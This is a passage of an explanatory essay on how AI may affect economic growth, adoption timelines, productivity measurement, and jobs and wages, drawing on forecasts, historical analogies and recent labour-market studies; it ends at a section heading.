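Growth and employment are harder to forecast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) notes that standard theory gives little guidance on jobs, because rapid technological change can raise or lower employment in the short run and leaves it unchanged in the long run. For a sense of scale, the median expert in a 2025 LEAP forecast expected AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030, about four times the 2025 level. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the share of tasks done with AI grows about threefold from mid-2026 in the modest scenario and more than eightfold in the substantial one. The measures differ, but the experts' forecast looks closer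 to the modest scenario.

Experts have, however, been slow to anticipate what AI can do. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model from Anthropic reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. This record is a reason to move forecasts of AI's abilities earlier, but it is weaker evidence about GDP, which also depends on how many firms use those abilities.

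The same panel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) fairly late. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, expects this to happen around 2050. Together, these answers imply only about a 20% chance by 2040, less than the 35% for levels 9 and 10. Either the experts believe that AI could far outdo the internet without reaching AGI, or their answers are not entirely consistent.

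### As big as the internet, or bigger than the Industrial Revolution?

Benedict Evans, an independent technology analyst, thinks AI is as big as the internet but no bigger. He sees it as the latest in a series of platform shifts, after mainframes, personal computers, the web and smartphones. Each created giant companies, changed how people worked, and then became an ordinary part of life. He also argues that nobody has a good theory of why today's AI models work so well, so nobody can predict how much better they will get.

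Earlier shifts are a sensible starting point, and most of the ten-year estimates are closer to Evans's view than to an effect ten times the internet's. But if AI can replace workers as well as help them, the comparison with smartphones no longer holds. Evans's second argument also allows for rapid improvement, because nobody can rule it out without a theory.

Leading AI developers expect much more. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the Guardian in 2025 that AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. He did not say how he measured size. People who sell AI and raise money for it benefit from making such predictions, but they also know more than most economists about what their next models can do.

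Many economists now take the possibility seriously too. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) presents a short statement released in July 2026 by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. They warn that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. Korinek considers the matter urgent because steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years. Cunningham, a researcher at METR, compares the situation to driving in fog.

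More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and the number was approaching 2,000 within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories included Paul Krugman, who had found no great boom after the internet arrived. No leading AI company signed as an organisation, but OpenAI's chief financial officer, Google's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder were among those who signed as individuals, according to Silicon Canals.

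The statement is weaker evidence for a huge effect than its list of signatories suggests, because they agreed only that AI "may" and "could" do these things. People who think such a transformation has a 10% chance could sign it as easily as people who expect it. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution attacked the statement but also accepts that AI might have big effects. He objects to the call for policymakers to steer the technology before they understand it, and thinks it was good that nobody steered the steam engine.

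Acemoglu signed as well. According to Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, he did so only after helping to revise the text, and he cared most about its call for AI that complements people. He thinks companies pursuing AGI are in effect trying to displace people from meaningful work. Someone can hold that view and still expect only a small gain in productivity, since a machine can take a worker's job without adding much to output. Korinek and colleagues found such a case when they modeled the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's disruption to workers and a slow supply of capital. GDP rose by 7.2%, but workers' total income fell by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP.

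## How long would the effects take to arrive?

An AI model that can do a job in tests adds nothing to GDP until people use it, and often adds little until they change how they work. Suppose a model learns to write accurate discharge letters for hospital patients. The first delay, from capability to product, lasts while a software company connects the model to patient records and satisfies privacy law. The second, from product to adoption, lasts while hospitals buy the product and persuade doctors to use it. Each doctor then saves a few minutes per letter, but there is a third delay, from adoption to reorganised work, because the hospital can treat more patients only if it also changes its ward rounds and pharmacy hours so that people go home earlier. The extra treatment then has to appear in national statistics, which measure health care badly.

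AI could shorten some of these four delays without shortening the others. Because a single long delay is enough to postpone large effects, anyone who expects them within five years has to explain how all four delays will shrink.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

The classic example of a long delay comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), a study of American factories by the economic historian Paul David. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through overhead shafts and belts. Owners packed the machines into tall, cramped buildings to keep them close to the engine.

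Factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s. In an interview with Krugman (2025), *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, Erik Brynjolfsson recounts David's finding that most owners put a large motor where the steam engine had been and changed little else. The big gains came 30 to 40 years later, after managers had realised that every machine could have its own small motor, which let them arrange machines in the order in which materials moved through the plant. Brynjolfsson says the new layout at least doubled productivity.

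Much of the delay made financial sense, because a steam-age mill still worked and its owner had already paid for it, so keeping it running was often cheaper than building a new one. This applies less to AI, since a law firm can use a chatbot without replacing its office. But a generation of managers also had to work out what electricity was for, and that reason for delay applies just as well to AI. Computers took less time than electricity. In 1987 Robert Solow complained that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth rose less than ten years later.

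### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising takes money and time before it raises productivity. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and then climbs above its starting point. Suppose the bakery's staff spend a tenth of their hours for two years learning to use AI and redesigning how they plan the baking.

| | Hours a week | Loaves a week | Measured loaves per hour |
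|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 400 | 4,000 | 10 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 400 | 3,600 | 9 |
| Year 3 onwards | 400 | 4,800 | 12 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and later jumps by a third, but both figures are misleading. In the first two years the staff also develop a better way to run the bakery, which statisticians don't count as output, although they would count a second oven as investment. From the third year the bakery benefits from this uncounted investment, so productivity appears to rise without a cause. The owner gives up 400 loaves a week for two years and then gains 800 a week, which makes up for the lost loaves by the end of year three.

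The J-curve is a reasonable explanation for disappointing early figures, but it can also be used to excuse a technology that will never pay off, since both cases start with the same costs. If the J-curve explanation is right, the firms that reorganised first should be clearly ahead of their rivals within a few years. The dip is not visible in total US productivity, which has grown faster since 2019 than it did in the 2010s.

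### Wide use and small savings

People have taken up generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, faster than they took up earlier technologies. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports a survey of Americans aged 18–64 and counts each technology's age from its first mass-market product. At the same age, a larger share of people used generative AI than had used the personal computer or the internet, and it also spread faster at work than the personal computer had. By August 2025, nearly three years after the launch of ChatGPT, 54.6% of working-age adults had used generative AI, according to Quality Digest. The same economists put use after three years at about 20% for the personal computer and 30% for the internet.

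Price explains part of this lead. A personal computer was a major purchase in the early 1980s, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot free. Because AI is so easy to try, the number of users is a poor measure of how much work AI does. The survey's measures of work are much lower.

| US workers aged 18–64 | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
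| Share of all work hours in which it helped | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours it saved | 1.4% | 2.2% |

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the figures for use and assisted hours, and Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* gives those for saved hours. Together they show how AI can be widely used but save little time overall. If users work average hours, AI helps them for about 16% of their time, or six and a half hours of a 40-hour week. Each hour of help saves about 20 minutes, so a user saves a little over two hours a week. The 61% of workers who don't use AI save nothing, so the average saving across all workers is 2.2% of working hours.

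Adoption is also uneven among people who do the same work. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of their main tasks they used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it, but no more than 70% used it for any single task. Clerical workers used it less than their work would suggest, possibly because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. People who had used AI for longer used it for more tasks, which suggests that the first use is the hardest to learn and that workers will use AI for more tasks over time.

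Firms differ just as much in their use of AI. Baily and colleagues compare a Census Bureau survey, in which about 17% of US firms used AI in March 2026, with a McKinsey survey in which 88% did. The Census Bureau's sample is representative and mostly small firms, while McKinsey's is mostly big corporations.

The estimate of saved time is rough because workers have to guess how long they would have taken without AI. It probably misses much of what agents do, because the highest answer workers can choose is "more than 4" hours a week. A programmer who hands two days of work to an agent counts the same as someone who saved five hours. Saved time also may not all become extra output, since people may spend some of it on longer breaks. Even so, the time saved grew by about half a percentage point a year between late 2024 and mid-2026. If all of that increase became extra output, it would already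 be twice the internet baseline.

A year and a half of data on the share of work hours that AI assists fits two trends. If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach half in about 30 years, but if it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will take about seven.

### The argument for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton, expect the effects to take longer. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will transform the economy gradually, over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that people will stay in control of it. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool whose effects depend on how people and institutions take it up, not because they think it is unimportant.

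Narayanan and Kapoor's argument starts with the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably. A model may pass the bar exam, but that doesn't show it can do a lawyer's job, because tests favour the parts of a job that are easy to mark. Developers can close this gap only by watching products fail in real use, which has to be slow where failures hurt people, as it was for self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool from the health-software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. It also took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its warnings came when doctors already suspected sepsis. Even after a product works, companies have to change jobs, contracts and rules around it, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason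 why better AI should make people do that much faster.

The sepsis tool was a much simpler kind of AI than today's models, so its failure is better evidence of hospitals' need for careful testing than of what AI can do now. The argument is strong for medicine, transport and law, but weaker for work where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. Programming is the clearest case, since AI went from suggesting lines to writing most of the code at leading AI companies within a few years.

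Critics replied that hundreds of millions of people had adopted ChatGPT almost at once. In *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that adoption should be judged by how people use it. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and were far better at hard questions, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users used one on a typical day. This is good evidence that people can ignore a better tool inside an app they already have, but weaker evidence of a lasting barrier, because the share rose several-fold within days after OpenAI began choosing the model automatically.

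Later in 2025 they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet, and that it would stop being a normal technology if someone soon built and deployed AI that could do everything people can. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether anyone will build such AI soon, and whether institutions could still slow it down.

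### The argument for a few years

People had to wait for cables, modems and home computers before they could use the internet, but AI runs on existing networks, and a company can add it to software its staff already use. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* says that cheap digital tools allow rapid adoption, and reports that 62% of US adults used generative AI by May 2026. Only about a quarter of those users did so every day, so existing networks have sped up people's first use of AI more than their reliance on it.

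Agents could also do much of the reorganising. Connecting AI to a firm's records, replacing old software and writing new procedures is mostly thinking and programming, which AI does well. Baily and colleagues describe agents that make medical appointments and submit insurance claims, and others that find and change files across a whole program. In the bakery, if agents cut the reorganisation from two years to two months, the owner would give up about 3,500 loaves instead of nearly 42,000. No earlier general-purpose technology could help to install itself, so this is the best reason to doubt that electricity's timetable applies. But agents cannot decide for a hospital who is liable for a mistake, or persuade staff to accept a plan that removes half their jobs.

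If established firms hesitate to adopt AI, new firms built around it can undercut them, so managers' own plans are a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. In the Stanford lab's summary, executives in seven countries expected only 4% of firms, on balance, to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years, but a new competitor could force them to change their minds. Retail shows that newcomers can still take decades to displace established firms. Amazon began selling online in the mid-1990s with no shops to protect, yet Brynjolfsson points out that online commerce is only now overtaking traditional commerce in many areas, 25 to 30 years later. A legal-services company built around AI could grow faster than Amazon because it needs no warehouses, but licences and physical equipment would slow any newcomer in hospitals, electricity supply and construction.

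The boldest forecasts are about AI's abilities. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Faster research would mainly bring new capabilities sooner, but the economy has yet to absorb many of the existing ones.

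### Tasks get longer faster than output grows

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon. METR first records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes those people, not the model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours, but on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

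The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

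A tenfold longer horizon doesn't mean ten times as much automated work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people whose times it uses were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and that an experienced employee would be faster. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, unlike most jobs. For work where errors are costly or hard to notice, METR (2026) thinks AI may have to succeed at least 98% of the time to be worth using. Better models need help less often, but their failures tend to be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

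Models are also weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap between tests and real work using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the horizons he inferred from test scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He put OpenAI's real horizon at about 12 minutes. The exact ratios are uncertain because he estimated the test horizons from a broader index of AI ability, not from METR's own results for those models, and because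 some of the requests in the company data may have been impossible for anyone to complete. Still, these errors would have to be enormous to account for a gap of more than thirtyfold.

National output has grown far more slowly than this. US labour productivity rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In December the Bureau revised this to 2.4%, and put average growth since the end of 2019 at 2.3% a year, only just above the long-run average. Productivity at non-financial corporations rose by 5.0% over the year, which is the most encouraging figure for optimists, but it is still preliminary and one year is too short to establish a trend.

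### Building AI is not the same as using it

A new data centre adds to GDP in the year a company builds it, whether or not anyone makes good use of it. Part of recent growth therefore comes from spending on AI rather than from gains in using it. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software, which makes up only about 4% of US GDP, accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI-related investment accounted for about 39% of growth in the first three quarters of that year, or roughly one percentage point of annual growth. The second figure is so much lower mainly because the rest of the economy grew faster in the third quarter.

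Even 39% is probably too high for data centres alone. Both calculations include software and computers that have little to do with AI. American companies also import many of their chips and servers, and GDP subtracts imports because other countries produced them. Without the build-out, some of the workers and money would have gone into other projects. The build-out was still adding to growth in late 2026. Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes an upward revision to that quarter's GDP partly to business investment in AI. The same revision raised measured productivity, so part of the improvement from 2.1% to 2.4% may come from building AI rather than using it.

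### Signs of a fast or slow change

If AI is to assist half of all US work hours by mid-2031, progress should be visible well before then. The rough thresholds below compare that five-year path with one on which current slow trends continue for about 30 years.

| Delay | What to measure | Latest figure | Five-year path, by the end of 2028 | 30-year path, by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
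| Capability to product | Length of real company tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | About 12 minutes (OpenAI) | A full working day | Less than an hour |
| Product to adoption | Share of US work hours that AI assists | 6.3% | 18% or more | About 10% |
| Adoption to reorganised work | Time saved per assisted hour | About 20 minutes | More than 30 minutes | Still about 20 minutes |
| Reorganised work to statistics | US productivity growth, three-year average | 2.3% a year since 2019 | Above 3.5% | Below 2.5% |

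The 3.5% threshold is a little above the 3.2% that US businesses averaged from 1995 to 2004, so ordinary good years would not reach it. Time saved per assisted hour may be the most useful early sign. It has not risen since late 2024, which suggests that people are using AI for more of their work but have not yet changed how they do it. In data from Bick and colleagues, AI saved about 4% of all work hours in the information sector, which includes software publishers, in early 2026, almost the same as a year earlier. The sample is small and the figures fluctuate, but a sector that uses AI so heavily should be among the first to benefit from reorganisation.

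Fast productivity growth would be convincing evidence of AI's effect only if it were strongest in the industries that use AI most and if output were rising too. Output per hour can jump in a recession because firms often lay off their least productive staff first.

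## What would happen to jobs and wages?

Output per hour can rise because the same staff produce more or because fewer staff produce the same amount, so higher productivity alone doesn't show whether AI is good for workers. That depends on how much of their work machines take over, how much more customers buy once prices fall, and how much new work appears for people.

### Displacement, demand and new tasks

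Suppose a bakery's staff work 400 hours a week, 100 of them kneading, and the owner buys a machine that does all the kneading. The staff can now bake the usual number of loaves in 300 hours. But bread has also become cheaper to make. If the owner lowers the price and sells 20% more, the staff work 360 hours. If the bakery also starts taking orders online, and someone spends 25 hours a week on them, the total is 385, so the staff lose 15 hours instead of 100. If sales had risen by a third, the extra baking alone would have restored all 400 hours.

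Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, estimated how automation and new tasks affected the demand for labour across the whole US economy. Between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced demand by about 0.48% a year, and new tasks raised it by about 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, automation reduced it by 0.70% a year, and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. According to NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, total pay per person grew by 2.5% a year in the earlier period, mostly because of rising productivity. It grew by about 1.3% a year in the later period.

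Acemoglu and Restrepo had no direct record of tasks, so they inferred changes from each industry's labour share. After allowing for changes in wages and prices, they counted an unexplained fall as automation and an unexplained rise as new tasks. Anything else that reduced the labour share, such as weaker competition between firms, would therefore look like automation. The data reasonably support a slowdown in new tasks, but the exact halving is less certain.

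They also warn about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace workers but save the firm little money. A supermarket that installs self-service tills needs fewer cashiers, but its prices hardly fall, so customers don't buy much more. A much more productive machine can be better for workers because it creates more demand for the work people still do.

With AI, new tasks are the least dependable of the three forces. Past machines could do only a narrow range of tasks, so when a new kind of work appeared, a person usually had to do it. An AI system that is general enough might learn the new task as quickly as a person could.

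### Part of a job, or all of it

The United States has more radiologists than it did in 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them because software would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Software has become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still struggle to fill radiology vacancies. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, carry out procedures and discuss results with other doctors. Rules on liability and payment help protect their jobs, and doctors keep ordering more scans.

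Pay can rise when AI automates part of a job and collapse when it automates all of it. In a made-up example, a radiologist spends an hour reading each patient's scan and an hour on everything else for that patient. AI then becomes able to do either half of this work for $20 a patient.

| | Patients a week | Price per patient | Cost of AI per patient | Radiologist's weekly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
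| No AI | 20 | $200 | $0 | $4,000 |
| AI reads the scans | 40 | $150 | $20 | $5,200 |
| AI can do both halves | 40 | $40 | $20 | $800 |

In the middle row, the radiologist earns 30% more even though the price per patient has fallen by a quarter, because she can treat twice as many patients. If the price had dropped below $120, she would have earned less than before. Hospitals will also employ fewer radiologists if there aren't enough patients for all of them to treat. In the last row, a machine can also do her half of the work for $20, and she would earn more in almost any other job.

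Driving is closer to a single task. Once a taxi can drive itself everywhere it needs to go, the driver has no other part of the job to spend more time on. Lorry drivers also secure loads and deal with customers, but a haulage company could give that work to staff at the depot.

The effect on pay and employment also depends on which part of a job is automated. David Autor and Neil Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), studied four decades of changes in US occupations. When automation removed the easy tasks, the remaining work required more expertise, so pay rose but fewer people could do the job. Pay fell and employment grew when automation removed the expert tasks, as happened in taxi driving once satellite navigation meant that new drivers no longer needed to know the streets. The radiologist in the example gains from AI only because the hour of work it leaves her still requires a radiologist.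 If a nurse could do that work, the radiologist's pay might fall well before AI could do her whole job.

### If machines could do nearly everything

For the whole economy, the same reasoning implies that wages would rise for a long time and then fall suddenly. Suppose people buy identical baskets of goods, and making a basket takes one hour of each of ten tasks. Machines take over one task after another, and displaced workers can always move to the remaining tasks. As long as machines are plentiful and cheap, nearly all the value of a basket goes to the people still working.

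| Tasks that still need people | Pay for an hour's work, in baskets |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.1 |

Pay rises tenfold while one task still needs people, then falls back to its original level when machines can do that task too. After that, an hour of a person's work is worth only as much as the same work done by a machine, and a basket takes ten such hours to make.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reach a similar result with a full model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). If there are always harder tasks that only people can do, and automation is slow enough, wages can rise indefinitely. If machines eventually do everything, wages collapse. Wages may start to fall before that point if firms automate faster than they can add equipment, because displaced workers then crowd into the few tasks left.

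The cost of a machine limits pay for any work it can do. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of hardware to match a human brain at $15,000 in 2023. Suppose a firm could buy a machine for that price that did everything an office worker does. If the machine lasted five years, ran day and night, used a kilowatt of electricity at ten cents an hour and was financed at 10% interest, it would cost about 60 cents an hour. No firm would pay a person much more than that for the same work, unless machines were in short supply.

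Economists who expect wages to hold up often point to comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is worse at everything can still find work doing what they are least bad at. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or give 20 haircuts an hour, while a person can write one report or give ten haircuts. If reports sell for $1, using the machine to cut hair for an hour costs its owner $100 in lost sales, or $5 a haircut. A person who charges slightly less can earn almost $50 an hour.

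That wage lasts only as long as machines are scarce. Once firms have built so many that an hour of machine time costs $2, a haircut costs ten cents and the person earns $1 an hour. The wage and the prices of reports and haircuts have all fallen by a factor of 50, so an hour's work still buys ten haircuts. But rents may not fall with them, because nobody can manufacture land. If a flat still costs $1,000 a month, the rent takes 1,000 hours of work instead of 20. Korinek and Suh likewise find that scarce natural resources can make the fall in wages worse. Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect that people could still find work, but it doesn't guarantee that they could live on the pay.

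Demand for services provided by people, such as childcare and live music, is a more promising source of income. If AI made the US economy ten times as large and people spent 10% of their income on these services, the workers who provided them would earn as much as the US economy produces today. Workers now earn about 60% of that amount, so total pay would rise by two thirds. If people spent only 3%, total pay would fall by half. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, or whether customers would still insist on a person when the alternative was a hundred times cheaper.

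### Employment so far

The US labour market at the end of 2026 is weak but not collapsing. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and the Labor Department lowered its figures for the previous two months by 78,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Unemployment fell to 4.0% as the labour force shrank by about 178,000 in the month (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). The labour force had shrunk by a million over the year. Hourly pay rose by 3% over the year, while prices rose by 3.7%.

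These figures fit several explanations. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be slowing hiring without raising unemployment. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation. Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, thinks firms can't find enough workers, but a shortage should have pushed pay up faster than prices. Investment in AI also helped manufacturers take on 13,000 people that month.

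Researchers therefore compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning the share of their tasks that AI can do or already does. The Budget Lab at Yale, an economic research centre, tracks the mix of occupations, which should shift away from exposed jobs if AI is replacing people on a large scale. The lab's first study found broad stability in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The mix was changing slightly faster than it had as the internet spread, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. In its update of 14 October 2026, the lab again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

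Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, measured exposure to AI by what people do with Claude at work, giving automated use twice the weight of assistance. By this measure, AI covers 75% of a computer programmer's tasks and none of a cook's. They found that the gap in unemployment between the most exposed quarter of workers and the 30% with no exposure has barely changed since late 2022. But workers aged 22–25 became about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, a result that only just reached statistical significance.

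The largest effects appear in data from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used these data to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. It found no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22–25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while employment in the other three fifths had grown by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap.

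The 19% gap came from firms hiring fewer newcomers rather than from job losses, since separations fell. Many young people also found work in less exposed occupations, so total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it for help. Base salaries followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations, but the payroll data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed jobs.

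*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a survey of AI use among 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours up to December 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, programmers and teachers. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but they had already done so before ChatGPT launched. After the launch, the pay and hours of users and non-users moved together so closely that average effects above 2% are very unlikely.

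Chatbot users' work had still changed. About 17% of users at firms with AI initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output, and 85% of all users put at least some of the time they saved into other work. The earnings of users who switched occupations grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. These users were too few to affect the average, and people often switch jobs for better pay anyway.

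### Why the studies disagree

Young Danes in several exposed occupations also lost ground after 2022, both at firms that encouraged chatbots and at firms that didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the whole American gap. However, the calculation would miss firms that stopped hiring because they expected AI to take over the work later, and the data end before agents came into wide use.

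Higher interest rates are another possible cause, because the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) argues that they don't explain why entry-level jobs were affected most. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as those in construction, mostly have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity narrows the estimated employment gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. However, the sensitivity measure relies on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it could understate the effect of higher rates on office jobs.

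Part of the fall was a correction after the pandemic. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30. The fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, and a simple correction should have stopped there. Leaving out technology firms also makes little difference.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halves to about nine points. If pandemic schooling produced weaker graduates, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of that effect.

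The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, it showed a gap of 13.2 points, while the Census Bureau's national survey showed a gap of 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources roughly agree on professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, but show gaps in opposite directions in education, health and public administration. The 19% shortfall is therefore more believable for young office workers than for young workers in general.

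Unemployment figures can miss such a change, because someone who fails to find a first job may stay at university or stop looking. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) tried to count these people by including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one. The resulting unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but even this broader rate did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) use the state's unemployment-insurance claims to look for layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from that group that college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI have lost work more often.

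There is less evidence on pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, reports a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in occupations highly exposed to AI and no effect on employment. The decline was largest among service workers, at 24.3%, and top earners had none. This is odd if AI is the cause, because office professionals use AI most. Low-paid workers had unusually large pay rises just after the pandemic, and the end of those rises could produce the same pattern.

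| Study | What it makes unlikely | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Yale Budget Lab | A mass movement out of exposed occupations | Losses confined to one age group |
| Anthropic | A rise of more than about one point in exposed workers' unemployment, relative to others | People who have never had a job, whose occupation the survey doesn't record |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Layoffs as the main reason for the gap among young workers | Young people hired by firms outside the sample |
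| Humlum and Vestergaard | Effects above 2% on Danish chatbot users' average pay or hours | Effects of agents, and damage that users and non-users share |
| Fairlie and Wu | A large jump in graduate unemployment by August 2026 | Graduates who settled for worse jobs |

AI probably explains part of the gap among young American workers. The gap kept widening after interest rates peaked and is concentrated where AI automates tasks, and exposed young workers have fallen furthest behind in the states that use Claude most. None of this proves that AI is the cause, because those states also have many technology firms and well-paid office jobs. Danish records for 2025 and 2026 would be a stronger test because they could show whether firms that use AI agents have cut entry-level hiring more than firms that don't.

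## Who would gain and who would lose over the decades?

Pay gaps among workers can shrink while the gap between workers and owners of capital grows. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI lowers the pay of cognitive workers, who earn more on average, and raises the pay of other workers, but nearly all of the extra income goes to owners of capital. AI could also widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

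### Workers AI helps and workers it replaces

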